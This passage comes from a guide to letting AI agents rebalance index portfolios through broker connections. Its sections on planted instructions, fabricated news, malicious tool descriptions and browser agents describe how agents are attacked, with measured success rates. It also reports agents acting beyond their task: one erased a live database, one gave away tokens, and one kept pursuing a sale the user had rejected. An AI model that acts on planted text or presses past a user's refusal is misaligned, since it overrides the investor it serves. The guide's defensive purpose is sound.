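| Alpaca | `client_order_id`, optional | Rejected, at least while the first order is active | The order tool accepts the identifier |
| tastytrade | `external-identifier`, optional | Accepted as a second order | Each order needs a new single-use token |
| Interactive Brokers | `cOID` | Breaks a rule that it must be unique for 24 hours | Its page on AI connections mentions no identifier |

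Alpaca's guidance on retrying orders after a timeout is inconsistent. Glama's *Place Stock Order*, a description of the tool in Alpaca's official MCP server, recommends an identifier for every order and says that retrying with the same identifier after a timeout is safe. Alpaca's guide to error messages asks for a unique identifier for each "active" order and tells users to check an order's status after a timeout before sending it again. The guide doesn't make clear whether an identifier still blocks a duplicate order once the first has filled.

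Kraken, a crypto exchange, checks for repeated identifiers only among open orders, so a retry there could buy again after the first order had filled. If Alpaca does the same, a retry could duplicate a purchase within seconds, because a small order for a large company's stock often fills that quickly. An investor can test this in a paper account by letting an order fill and then sending it again with the same identifier.

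Alpaca also has an "Idempotency-Key", a label for requests that makes an identical repeat return the original result instead of acting twice. It doesn't work for ordinary stock orders, which aren't among the supported requests listed in Alpaca's *Standardized Idempotency-Key documentation on idempotent endpoints* (2026). An agent that read about the key could wrongly assume that it would prevent duplicate stock orders.

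At tastytrade, the identifier only helps the customer find an order afterwards. The MCP server's single-use tokens stop an exact replay, but an agent that restarts the list can still duplicate orders because it receives a new token after each new dry run.

Interactive Brokers' 24-hour rule applies to its Web API, which customers' own programs use to connect. The rule would not prevent duplicate orders if an interrupted order list restarted two days later.

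### Restarting without buying twice

tastytrade's advice for an uncertain order is to look for its identifier among the account's orders, and to resubmit only if it isn't there. For a whole list, the repair has more steps:

1. Stop sending orders and wait a minute or two, since a delayed request may still reach the broker.
2. Fetch every order since the list began, including filled, cancelled and rejected ones. In a list of open orders only, a filled order looks as if it never arrived.
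3. Match the broker's orders to the saved identifiers. Suppose 305 of the 312 have filled, 3 have filled in part and are still open, 3 were rejections, and order 312 is absent.
4. Find out why the broker rejected the 3 orders, so that the next attempt doesn't fail for the same reason.
5. Fetch the current positions, cash and prices.
6. Calculate a new list from these figures, counting open orders as well as shares already held. In this example it has 192 orders: the 188 that the agent never sent, the 3 rejections and the absent one.
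7. Save new identifiers for the new orders and send them. An old identifier could lead the broker to reject an order that the portfolio needs.
8. When every order has filled or ended, reconcile the agent's records with the broker's.

It is easy to forget the open orders in step 6. Suppose the target is 1.6 shares, of which 1 has filled and 0.6 is still on order. The correct new order is zero. A program that subtracts only the shares held orders another 0.6, and the investor ends up with 2.2.

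To reconcile its records with the broker's, the program should check that the shares of each stock held at the start, plus purchases and minus sales, equal the shares the broker now reports. It should check cash the same way, allowing for fees and dividends. A split or spin-off can explain a difference in shares, but the program should stop and ask the user about any difference it can't explain.

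This comparison catches duplicates and missing fills, but not a wrong target, because the agent's record and the broker's then agree.

Once no orders are open and the broker's figures are up to date, the investor can recover even without saved records by calculating a new order list from the actual holdings. The new list will contain only the purchases still needed. An agent that always recalculates before resuming is therefore much safer than one that tries to continue an old list.

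### Knight Capital's uncounted fills

Ordinary software can also keep buying because it doesn't register that earlier orders have filled. The best-known case occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old function in the router used to count the shares traded and stop when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, moved the counter to another part of the code in 2005, and never retested the function.

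In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, certain orders switched the old function back on on that server. The function kept sending orders because it no longer counted the fills. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades for 397 million shares and lost more than 460 million dollars. The trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably not have stopped them. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

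An investor's program can easily compare the orders it sends with the approved list. If the list has 500 orders, the program should refuse to send a 501st without a new approval. It should also keep a running total of purchases for each stock and stop buying it when the total reaches the amount on the list.

### When the agent loses its own record

If each order and its reply take 300 tokens, a session that places 500 orders uses 150,000 tokens. When a session gets too long for the model, many applications replace the older messages with a summary. A summary such as "Bought most of the stocks on the list" may be accurate, but the agent can't determine from it whether order 207 was sent. A restart can also erase the summary.

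In February 2026 a crypto agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a restart. Its maker, pashpashpash, explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent $50,000, trading tools and an X account. According to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), he had also told it to "make no mistakes". Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

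The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money. Then its session crashed because a tool call contained a name over the 200-character limit. OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent, normally prompts an agent to save important facts to files before it summarises a long session, but the crash bypassed that step.

The maker started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent resumed the habit but missed that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about 320 dollars, it bought about 300 dollars' worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million for the new purchase and sent him everything.

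Estimates of the loss vary widely:

- The agent put it at about 250,000 dollars, according to Finder.
- The maker put it at about 450,000 dollars.
- SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at about 441,000 dollars on paper and reported that the recipient sold them for only about 40,000.

The explanation is the maker's own reconstruction. The agent did read records of the old session, but it's unclear whether they included the balance. Memory loss alone wasn't enough to cause the mistake, since the agent could have avoided it by looking up how many tokens it had just bought or by comparing the balance before and after the purchase.

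An agent managing the replica could also confuse the size of an order with the size of the position. Suppose it buys 0.4 of an Apple share by mistake and the investor asks it to undo the purchase. The order record shows 0.4 shares, but the position now shows 24.4. If the agent uses the position to decide how much to sell, it will sell all 24.4 shares instead of 0.4.

Many agents also have a memory file that they keep between sessions. It is useful for storing the investor's rules and the identifiers of an unfinished order list, but not share counts, which go out of date with every trade, split and reinvested dividend. If the file lists 20 Apple shares and the broker reports 24, the agent should use the broker's figure and find out why they differ before it trades Apple.

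### Testing agents with false position records

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when an agent's information about its own holdings is wrong. Two kinds of agent each started with 5,000 dollars in simulated money. One chose its tools freely, and the other followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading. Both traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index on replayed October prices, without trading costs.

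In one experiment, researchers altered the holdings that two agents read and kept the true holdings in a separate log. The first agent always saw zero shares of a chosen stock, and the second always saw the same positive number.

| Agent | False holding | What it did | Return with true records | Return with false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of tools | Always zero | Kept buying the stock | 7.81% | 9.83% |
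| Fixed stages | Always the same positive number | Kept selling the stock | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The second agent sold shares it didn't own, which left it with a growing short position while prices rose. Its account ended at $1,928.82. An account that bars short selling would have prevented most of that loss, though the agent could still have sold every share it owned.

The first agent's return improved because the stock it kept buying went up. Its largest holding averaged 44% of the portfolio, compared with 26% when the records were correct. An investor who looked only at the return would have thought the agent was doing well. This is a good reason to compare both a replica's holdings and its performance with the index.

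Yan and colleagues also added invented trades to the files where the agents stored their positions, which is closer to a memory file that has drifted from the broker's records. The first agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the second's went from a 0.99% gain to a 0.17% loss. Nothing dramatic happened on any one day, so a limit on sudden losses might not have caught the problem.

These results cover a single month, and the false readings continued throughout, though a broker's data would rarely stay wrong that long. The agents were free to pick stocks, so their returns don't predict how much a replica would lose. But the repeated buying follows from the order formula, which produces another order for the full target every time a holding reads zero.

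In a test with false prices but untampered position records, the first agent bought 9 Apple shares on 22 October and sold them the next day. On 24 October it decided to do nothing because it mistakenly counted them as still held. This is only one case, but rereading the positions before each decision would have exposed the error.

### Stopping an agent in mid-list

An investor who sees orders going wrong needs to stop the agent first and then deal with the orders already at the broker. If the investor cancels the orders first, an agent that is still running may treat them as gaps and send them again. Revoking the agent's access at Interactive Brokers leaves pending orders in place, so a partly filled order can keep filling afterwards.

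After cutting off access, the investor should check the open orders in the broker's own app or on its website. Closing the chat window may not stop a script that the agent has started on the investor's computer. An order may also fill before its cancellation takes effect, so the investor needs to check the positions again afterwards.

The investor should cancel the open orders if the agent has the wrong quantities. But if the agent crashed after making the correct sales, and the open purchase orders are also correct, leaving them open puts the cash back into the index. An investor who can't tell which has happened can cancel the orders and finish the next day.

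Knight's staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For a replica, a few written conditions would be enough. The investor would disconnect the agent if cash goes negative, a holding exceeds its target by more than the drift band, or the agent places more orders than the list contains.

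## False news and planted instructions in what the agent reads

An agent with accurate records can still trade badly because of something a stranger wrote. In a prompt injection, a web page, email or other text that the model reads as data contains an instruction, and the model carries it out as if it came from the user. With false information, the model still does what the user asked, but bases its decisions on something untrue.

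A hidden command in a web page telling the model to sell stock is a prompt injection. A forged notice that Apple is leaving the index is false information, and an agent that sold the investor's $6,000 of Apple stock because of it would be following its instructions correctly. A filter that looks for suspicious commands might catch the prompt injection but would miss the forged notice, because the notice contains no command.

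### A test with fabricated news

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two threats over about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. The main agent was a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI. It received a stock's price and technical indicators, the account's position and a news feed, then replied with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The researchers added one item to the feed and checked whether the action or the number of shares changed. Fabricated information changed the decision 62% of the time, and planted instructions changed it 14% of the time. In 150 runs with nothing added, the decision never changed.

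The 62% comes from an agent whose job was to trade on news, so it is weak evidence about an agent with a different job. The 14% is probably too low for an agent connected to a broker, because the test agent had no tools and instructions to misuse one could not work as intended. Excluding those attempts raises the figure only to 16%, but the test still doesn't cover an agent that can read email and place orders.

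Two false reports about company executives changed the agent's decision in every run on all 15 stocks. Rewording the same claim could cut its success rate from 100% to zero, which suggests the agent responded to how a report sounded and not to any evidence behind it. Surrounding a false report with up to 240 ordinary headlines didn't weaken its effect.

Larger models resisted the attacks better, but not well enough to rely on. Five of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-4o ignored fake indicator readings because they contradicted figures it already had, but it had no data to check a false report of an arrest against. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false items were labelled as adversarial, which a real attacker wouldn't do, but it changed its decision in 46% of runs when the same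 items appeared as ordinary headlines.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found the same pattern in a test on compliance documents. Falsified content succeeded against GPT-4o in every trial, while instructions to override its task succeeded in 30% of trials. Averaged over all types of attack, the success rate was 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

### Newer models and old hoaxes

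Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three more recent models, all among their makers' cheaper models. Each managed 300 shares of one stock and received a single unsourced headline about an SEC investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case, nearly always the whole position.

The researchers also tested the three models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything on the fake press release that cut 2.2 billion dollars from the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. They differed on a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Luna almost always held its shares, usually replying that the report needed confirmation, while Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. When the post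 named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised the old story, which would not help it with a new hoax.

Luna's results also show that a good score on prompt-injection tests is not enough. In OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages succeeded against Luna only 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a model that refuses planted instructions can still act on false news.

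### How often planted instructions work now

The best current models resist planted instructions much better than those of a year ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 0.21% of the time, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded at an estimated rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

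If each attack had a 0.21% chance of success, and an agent met one on each of the year's 252 trading days, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9979^252, or about 41%, assuming the attacks were independent. Few private investors would meet that many attacks, but an agent that reads the open web every day meets more of them than an agent that doesn't.

A newer model isn't necessarily more resistant to attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The rate against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was also 8.4%, but the attacks cut its score on its assigned tasks from 75% to 53%. An attack that fails to take control of the agent could therefore still leave a self-built portfolio's rebalancing unfinished.

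### Leaving the news out

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes both recording a news item's source and confirming the item with a second source. Wang and Saxena gave full marks in only 9 of 75 security ratings, each time because the design left out the vulnerable part, such as long-term memory or live tools. Individual ratings are uncertain, since a language model that scored the same designs disagreed with about half of the ratings, but anyone can check whether a design leaves out a vulnerable part.

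An index investor can give the agent less to read than most investors can, because the order formula doesn't use news. Price moves alone create no orders, so even if a hoax or genuine bad news halves a company's share price, the correct order is still zero. The index keeps a troubled company until S&P removes it, so selling early would add tracking error even if the sale turned out well.

Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which 400 agents reacted to one fake headline. The agents' trades drove a stock from 100 dollars to about 91, and it recovered within minutes. If an investor's agent sold 24 Apple shares 9% below their 250-dollar price in a similar drop and bought them back after the recovery, the investor would lose 540 dollars before tax, equal to 18 years of fees at the cheapest index fund.

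The simplest protection is to switch off web search and browsing in the AI application, disconnect email and news services, and start the rebalancing in a new conversation. Telling the model to ignore the news is weaker because the text still reaches it. Interactive Brokers promotes its connection for research as well as trading, with sample requests about analysts' expectations and companies linked to AI spending. An investor who wants such research can do it in a separate conversation with no broker connected.

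Giving the agent access to email adds another risk. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, in applications that included email and web browsing. Under the default policy, which tells the model when to ask the user first, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% and the rate of data leaks was 4.5%. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use. Even so, there is no reason to give a rebalancing agent access to email.

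### The text that remains

Without news, the agent still depends on some text and data from outside:

| What the agent still reads | What a false version could cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Index notices | Selling a company that hasn't left the index | Wait until a fund's published holdings show the same change |
| Fund holdings | Wrong weights across the portfolio | Compare with the previous day's file and with another fund on the same index |
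| Messages about splits and mergers | Buying or selling several times the right amount | Compare with the shares the broker reports and the company's own filing |
| Prices | Wrong share quantities and limit prices | Compare with a second price source |
| Tool descriptions | Using the wrong tool, or the right one wrongly | Save the approved text and stop if it changes |
| Replies from other people's servers | Any of the above, or a planted instruction | Disconnect those servers before trading |

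Comparing the fund's holdings with S&P's notices catches forged notices as well as incomplete downloads, because someone who forges a notice that Apple is leaving the index can't make the fund manager sell Apple. Waiting for the fund's file may delay a genuine change by a day, but this costs little. If a new member has a target holding of $50 and rises 5% on its first day, the replica misses a gain of $2.50.

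The two sources have to be independent. A news site that repeats a forged notice adds no evidence, and neither does a second website that copies its list of members from the first. A familiar name isn't proof either. As Wang and Saxena point out, the hoaxes they replayed arrived through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking only the source's label would probably have let them all through.

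A split is easier to confirm. If a message announces a four-for-one split in Apple but the broker still reports 24 shares at about 250 dollars, either the message is false or the split hasn't reached the account. The program should wait in both cases.

The model that reads the notices can run in its own session without access to the broker. It can return only a ticker, the word "add" or "remove" and a date, which the order program reads after the user has confirmed them. Because this model cannot trade, an instruction planted in a notice could at most make it return a false entry, which the check against the fund's holdings should catch.

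Agents that write and run their own code need the same separation. Wang and Saxena found that ContestTrade, one of the academic designs, runs model-written code directly on the user's computer while news and social media posts are in the same conversation. A planted headline could therefore cause a program to run on that computer. An investor who asks a model to write the rebalancing program should finish and test it before connecting any outside text.

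### Tool descriptions and unfamiliar servers

An MCP server's tool descriptions go to the model, so whoever runs the server can write text that the model reads before the user asks for anything. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, quotes the July 2026 MCP specification as saying that descriptions of a tool's behaviour "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server".

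Even a server that can't place trades can be dangerous. Suppose the investor connects the broker's server and a free stock-data server to the same conversation. The data server has no order tool, but the model reads its replies and can call the broker's order tool, so an instruction planted in a reply could cause a trade through the broker's genuine server. Connecting only the broker's server while the agent trades prevents this, and an ordinary program can fetch the stock data instead.

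*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce and finance, lists malicious add-ons that empty an agent's digital wallet among the threats. It concentrates on cryptocurrency and automated payments, where an agent may control the money directly. At a stockbroker, the damage depends on what the connection permits. An unknown server with a trading key could place bad orders, and one with permission to transfer money could steal it.

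A server program that runs on the user's own computer can still be unsafe, because it can send data elsewhere and an update can change what it does. Anyone who has to use one should keep to a version they have checked and give it a read-only key if the broker offers one.

### What the AI company and the server receive

When an agent's model runs on an AI company's computers, that company receives every tool result the agent reads. A request to rebalance can therefore disclose all 500 positions, with their costs and gains. Interactive Brokers says a connected AI can analyse information including positions, balances, account activity and exposures, and its sample requests also cover the day's orders and cash in each currency. The broker says it does not control the AI platforms. The AI company's terms and the customer's privacy settings there determine what happens to the data afterwards.

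The share counts in a list of S&P 500 stocks reveal the size of the account, and the purchase dates show when the investor had money to invest. Missing stocks can reveal more, since an employee who excludes her own company gives the AI company a clue to where she works.

The broker's own server is safer than an unknown one partly because the broker already has all this information, so the AI company is the only new recipient. If someone else hosts the server, that operator also sees the requests and replies that pass through it. If the server connects with the customer's access key, the operator may hold that key too, and could use it to read the account or trade in it without the agent.

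Keys can also leak by accident. In the code for FinRobot, another of the academic designs, Wang and Saxena found that a failed download of a company filing sends the model an error message containing the data service's access key. FinAgent, a third design, prints a market-data key on the screen. These keys were for data services, but the same mistake with a broker's key could expose the account. An investor who finds a key in a chat or a log should cancel it at the broker, since deleting the conversation doesn't stop the key from working.

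The model rarely needs data on the whole account. If an ordinary program fetches the positions and calculates the orders, the model may need only the four orders in the December index change and any problem the program couldn't resolve. An investor who uploads a file instead can remove the name, account number and purchase dates, leaving only the tickers and share counts. Customers of Interactive Brokers can end a connection under "Manage Third-Party Consents" in its Client Portal, but doing so doesn't retrieve the data the AI company has already received.

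### Agents that work through a browser

Some agents click through websites as a person would, which lets them use brokers that have no server for AI. If the investor is logged in to the browser, such an agent may be able to use everything the website offers, including pages for transfers and personal details. Interactive Brokers warns that this arrangement gives the agent full control of the account.

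It also exposes the agent to more planted text. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Even with safeguards, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 57.1%. Newer models would probably do better, but the same model did much worse in one setting than in the other, so the setting clearly matters.

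If a broker has no server, the investor can give the agent a file of the holdings and enter the orders by hand. The agent then doesn't need a browser and has no access to the account.

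## Where users trust the agent too much

Broker limits and careful handling of outside text still leave some mistakes for the investor to catch, but many investors tend to trust what an AI tells them. Financial Planning Today's *FCA survey shows worrying misunderstandings about AI* reports on a July 2026 survey of investors by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Among people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% who trusted the press. Nearly a third of investors expected compensation if AI advice went wrong.

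Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how it leads people to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. An investor replicating an index makes the first mistake by approving an order for 16 shares when the target is 1.6, and the second by not noticing that the agent left a company off the list.

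### A fluent explanation can be wrong

Inskip told Claude that she expected USO, a fund that follows the price of oil, to rise from about $128 to $140 within two weeks. She asked it to draft a bull call spread, in which the investor buys an option to purchase the fund at $130 and sells an option to purchase it at $140. When the options expire, the spread is worth the amount by which the fund's price exceeds $130, up to $10 a share.

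Claude compared two spreads, one expiring on 14 August and the other on 21 August, that each cost about $2.80 a share. It chose the later one, partly because it offered "an extra week of time for the same cost".

The extra week had a cost. If the fund reached 140 dollars on 13 August, the earlier spread would be worth about 8.30 dollars a share and the later one about 6.30. The later spread would be worth less because the option the investor sold would still have eight days in which it could gain a lot, and its value is subtracted from the spread's. An option contract normally covers 100 shares, so the difference is about 200 dollars per contract. The later spread would do better if the fund reached 140 dollars a week late, so choosing it was defensible, but the reason Claude gave was false.

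Claude's other reason was sound. One of the later options had about eight times as many contracts outstanding, which makes it easier to trade. Inskip points out that the flawed reasoning sounded just as confident. Claude also correctly calculated that the fund would have to move about 0.8 standard deviations to reach 140, but didn't add that the chance of this was only about one in five.

An agent managing a self-built index portfolio can make mistakes that sound like ordinary rebalancing. If it uses last quarter's index weights, for example, it might write, "Apple is now overweight after its strong quarter, so I am trimming it by 1,000 dollars," when the current weights require no trade.

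### How far a chatbot can sway a choice

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether people notice bad advice when a decision has one right answer. Participants first chose how much to invest, from 15 to 100 units per period, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end.

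For someone investing 100 units, the first fund leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units before any growth and the second leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so the second is better whatever the index does. The first is better for anyone investing 66 units or less. The researchers told the chatbot which fund to promote and did not tell the participants they had done so.

| Advice | Chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
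| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 87% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34% |
| Another participant promoting the worse fund | 49% |

The chatbot also swayed people who would probably have chosen well on their own. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88% picked the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling participants that a bank might profit from their choice made no measurable difference.

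The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give bad advice. When they asked the same model neutrally, it found the better fund 99% of the time. The experiment shows that many people can't recognize bad advice from an agent, but it doesn't show how often an agent gives it without being told to. Good advice also helped a lot. Among people who invested 66 units or less, correct choices rose from 28% to 74% when a neutrally presented chatbot promoted the right fund.

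People may even prefer a worse adviser. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people played investors with set preferences and discussed stocks with a chatbot. They were more satisfied with an outgoing persona than with a conscientious one, although the outgoing one gave worse advice.

People don't always follow advice they like. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who discussed a charitable donation with an AI made much the same decisions as those who had advice from a person or no advice. This may not hold for trading, because most people have their own views about giving to charity but few have a view on whether an order should be for 1.6 shares or 16.

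*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A user can easily check a line such as "24 shares held, 24 wanted, 0 to trade" against the account and the index data, but a paragraph about Apple's strong quarter is hard to check. In *Our AI Journey* (2026), an article on Interactive Brokers' website, the market-analysis company Visual Sectors tells traders to act only after human review, "not directly from a persuasive paragraph".

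### What ten good trades prove

Interactive Brokers requires ten approved trades before it lets an agent trade alone, and an investor elsewhere might set a similar test. Suppose all ten trades are correct. If the agent gets each trade wrong with probability p, the chance of ten correct trades in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

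p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

An agent that gets one trade in four wrong could pass a ten-trade test with a little luck. An agent that passes may have a far lower error rate, but ten trades are too few to show it.

| Trades without an error | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of a mistake in the next four orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11% |
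| 500 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

An investor needs about 3,000 trades without a mistake to show that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 trades if one is wrong. An investor who traded only on changes to the S&P 500 would place roughly 40 orders a year at the pace of the second half of 2026, and would need 75 years to reach 3,000.

The calculation assumes that every trade has the same chance of error and that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another. In practice, the chance of error can depend on the kind of trade. An agent that handles ordinary purchases perfectly but misreads every stock split will pass a trial of ten ordinary purchases and fail at the first split. The trial's results apply only to the kinds of trade it included, and they may no longer apply after the AI company updates the model. Whoever runs the trial will also count a mistake as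 a success if nobody notices it.

A short trial catches faults that happen often. An agent that gets half its trades wrong has less than a 0.1% chance of getting ten in a row right. The trial also shows whether the connection works, whether the agent is using the right account and whether the broker accepts its fractional orders. An investor can learn more from ten trades by including awkward ones, such as a company with two share classes or a sale from a particular tax lot.

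Paper trading makes a longer trial possible, but it leaves out dividends, fees and realistic fills. A new paper account also has no old tax lots and no link to the investor's IRA, so the investor can't use it to test whether the agent will sell the wrong lot or cause a wash sale. People also have less reason to read an order carefully when no money is at stake, so a paper trial gives little evidence of how the investor will behave with real money.

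An agent that has worked well can also fail when its surroundings change. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent confused what was real with what was safe to delete, and it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. His hosting provider helped him recover the data, but an investor can't undo sales made by an agent that mistook a live account for a paper-trading account.

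### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar basket

Professional traders also approve orders without noticing obvious mistakes. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell a basket of European stocks worth 58 million dollars. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's regulator of banks and large investment firms, explain what happened:

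1. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than 7,600 dollars, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth 444 billion dollars.
2. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.
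3. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks that the trader couldn't override, and these stopped orders worth 248 billion dollars. The trader dismissed all the others without scrolling through them.
4. A final confirmation showed the value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars. The trader clicked "OK".
5. Other controls blocked or suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup sold 1.4 billion dollars of stock before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order.

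A Citigroup trader in London placed a basket order even though the final confirmation showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. Citigroup lost 48 million dollars, and two regulators fined it a total of about 62 million pounds. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none.

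The trader discovered the mistake by looking at a separate risk system, which showed a growing short position of 800 million dollars instead of the expected long position of about 1.1 billion. The field checked earlier couldn't reveal the mistake because it only repeated the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign.

An agent could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it is meant to buy $100 of Apple stock but enters 100 as the number of shares, the order comes to $25,000. A summary reading "Apple: 100" would look right to an investor expecting that number.

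### How often people approve an agent's requests

Users approve 97% of the individual permission requests they get from Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure is for programming rather than trading. Most requests are probably harmless, so it doesn't prove that people approve them carelessly.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An investor who approves 500 orders one by one would still have 450 left after the first 50.

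The testers weren't working on their own projects, and an investor whose money is at stake would probably be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to support a product change called "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of asking the user. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An investor who expects Claude to ask before every order should check this setting. An automated check can detect a destructive command, but it can't detect that an order for 16 shares should be for 1.6 unless it has the portfolio's targets.

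People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

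*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than because they trust it more. Both explanations could be true of different people. Either way, watching and interrupting an agent works better in programming, where people can undo many mistakes, than in trading, where an order may fill before anyone reacts.

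### Why people miss the mistake

Fatigue is only part of the problem, because many requests don't give users enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted without prompting the user, for example because the user had turned approvals off. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

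Similarly, an order ticket can show a sale of 10 shares at 50 dollars without showing that the investor's IRA bought the same stock last week, which can make the investor forfeit the tax loss. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action".

Writing rules in advance doesn't help much if the rules only require the agent to ask for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of users wrote their own permission rules. The agent still carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. An investor who writes "Refuse any sale above 500 dollars" makes the decision in advance, while "Ask me before any large sale" leaves it for a moment when they may be tired or in a hurry.

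An agent may also keep pursuing an action after the user rejects it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, and the agent carried on using another approach. An investor who rejects a sale of 4 Apple shares could then get two requests to sell 2 each. It is safer for a rejection to stop the agent until the investor gives a new instruction.

### The case for approval, and for doing without it

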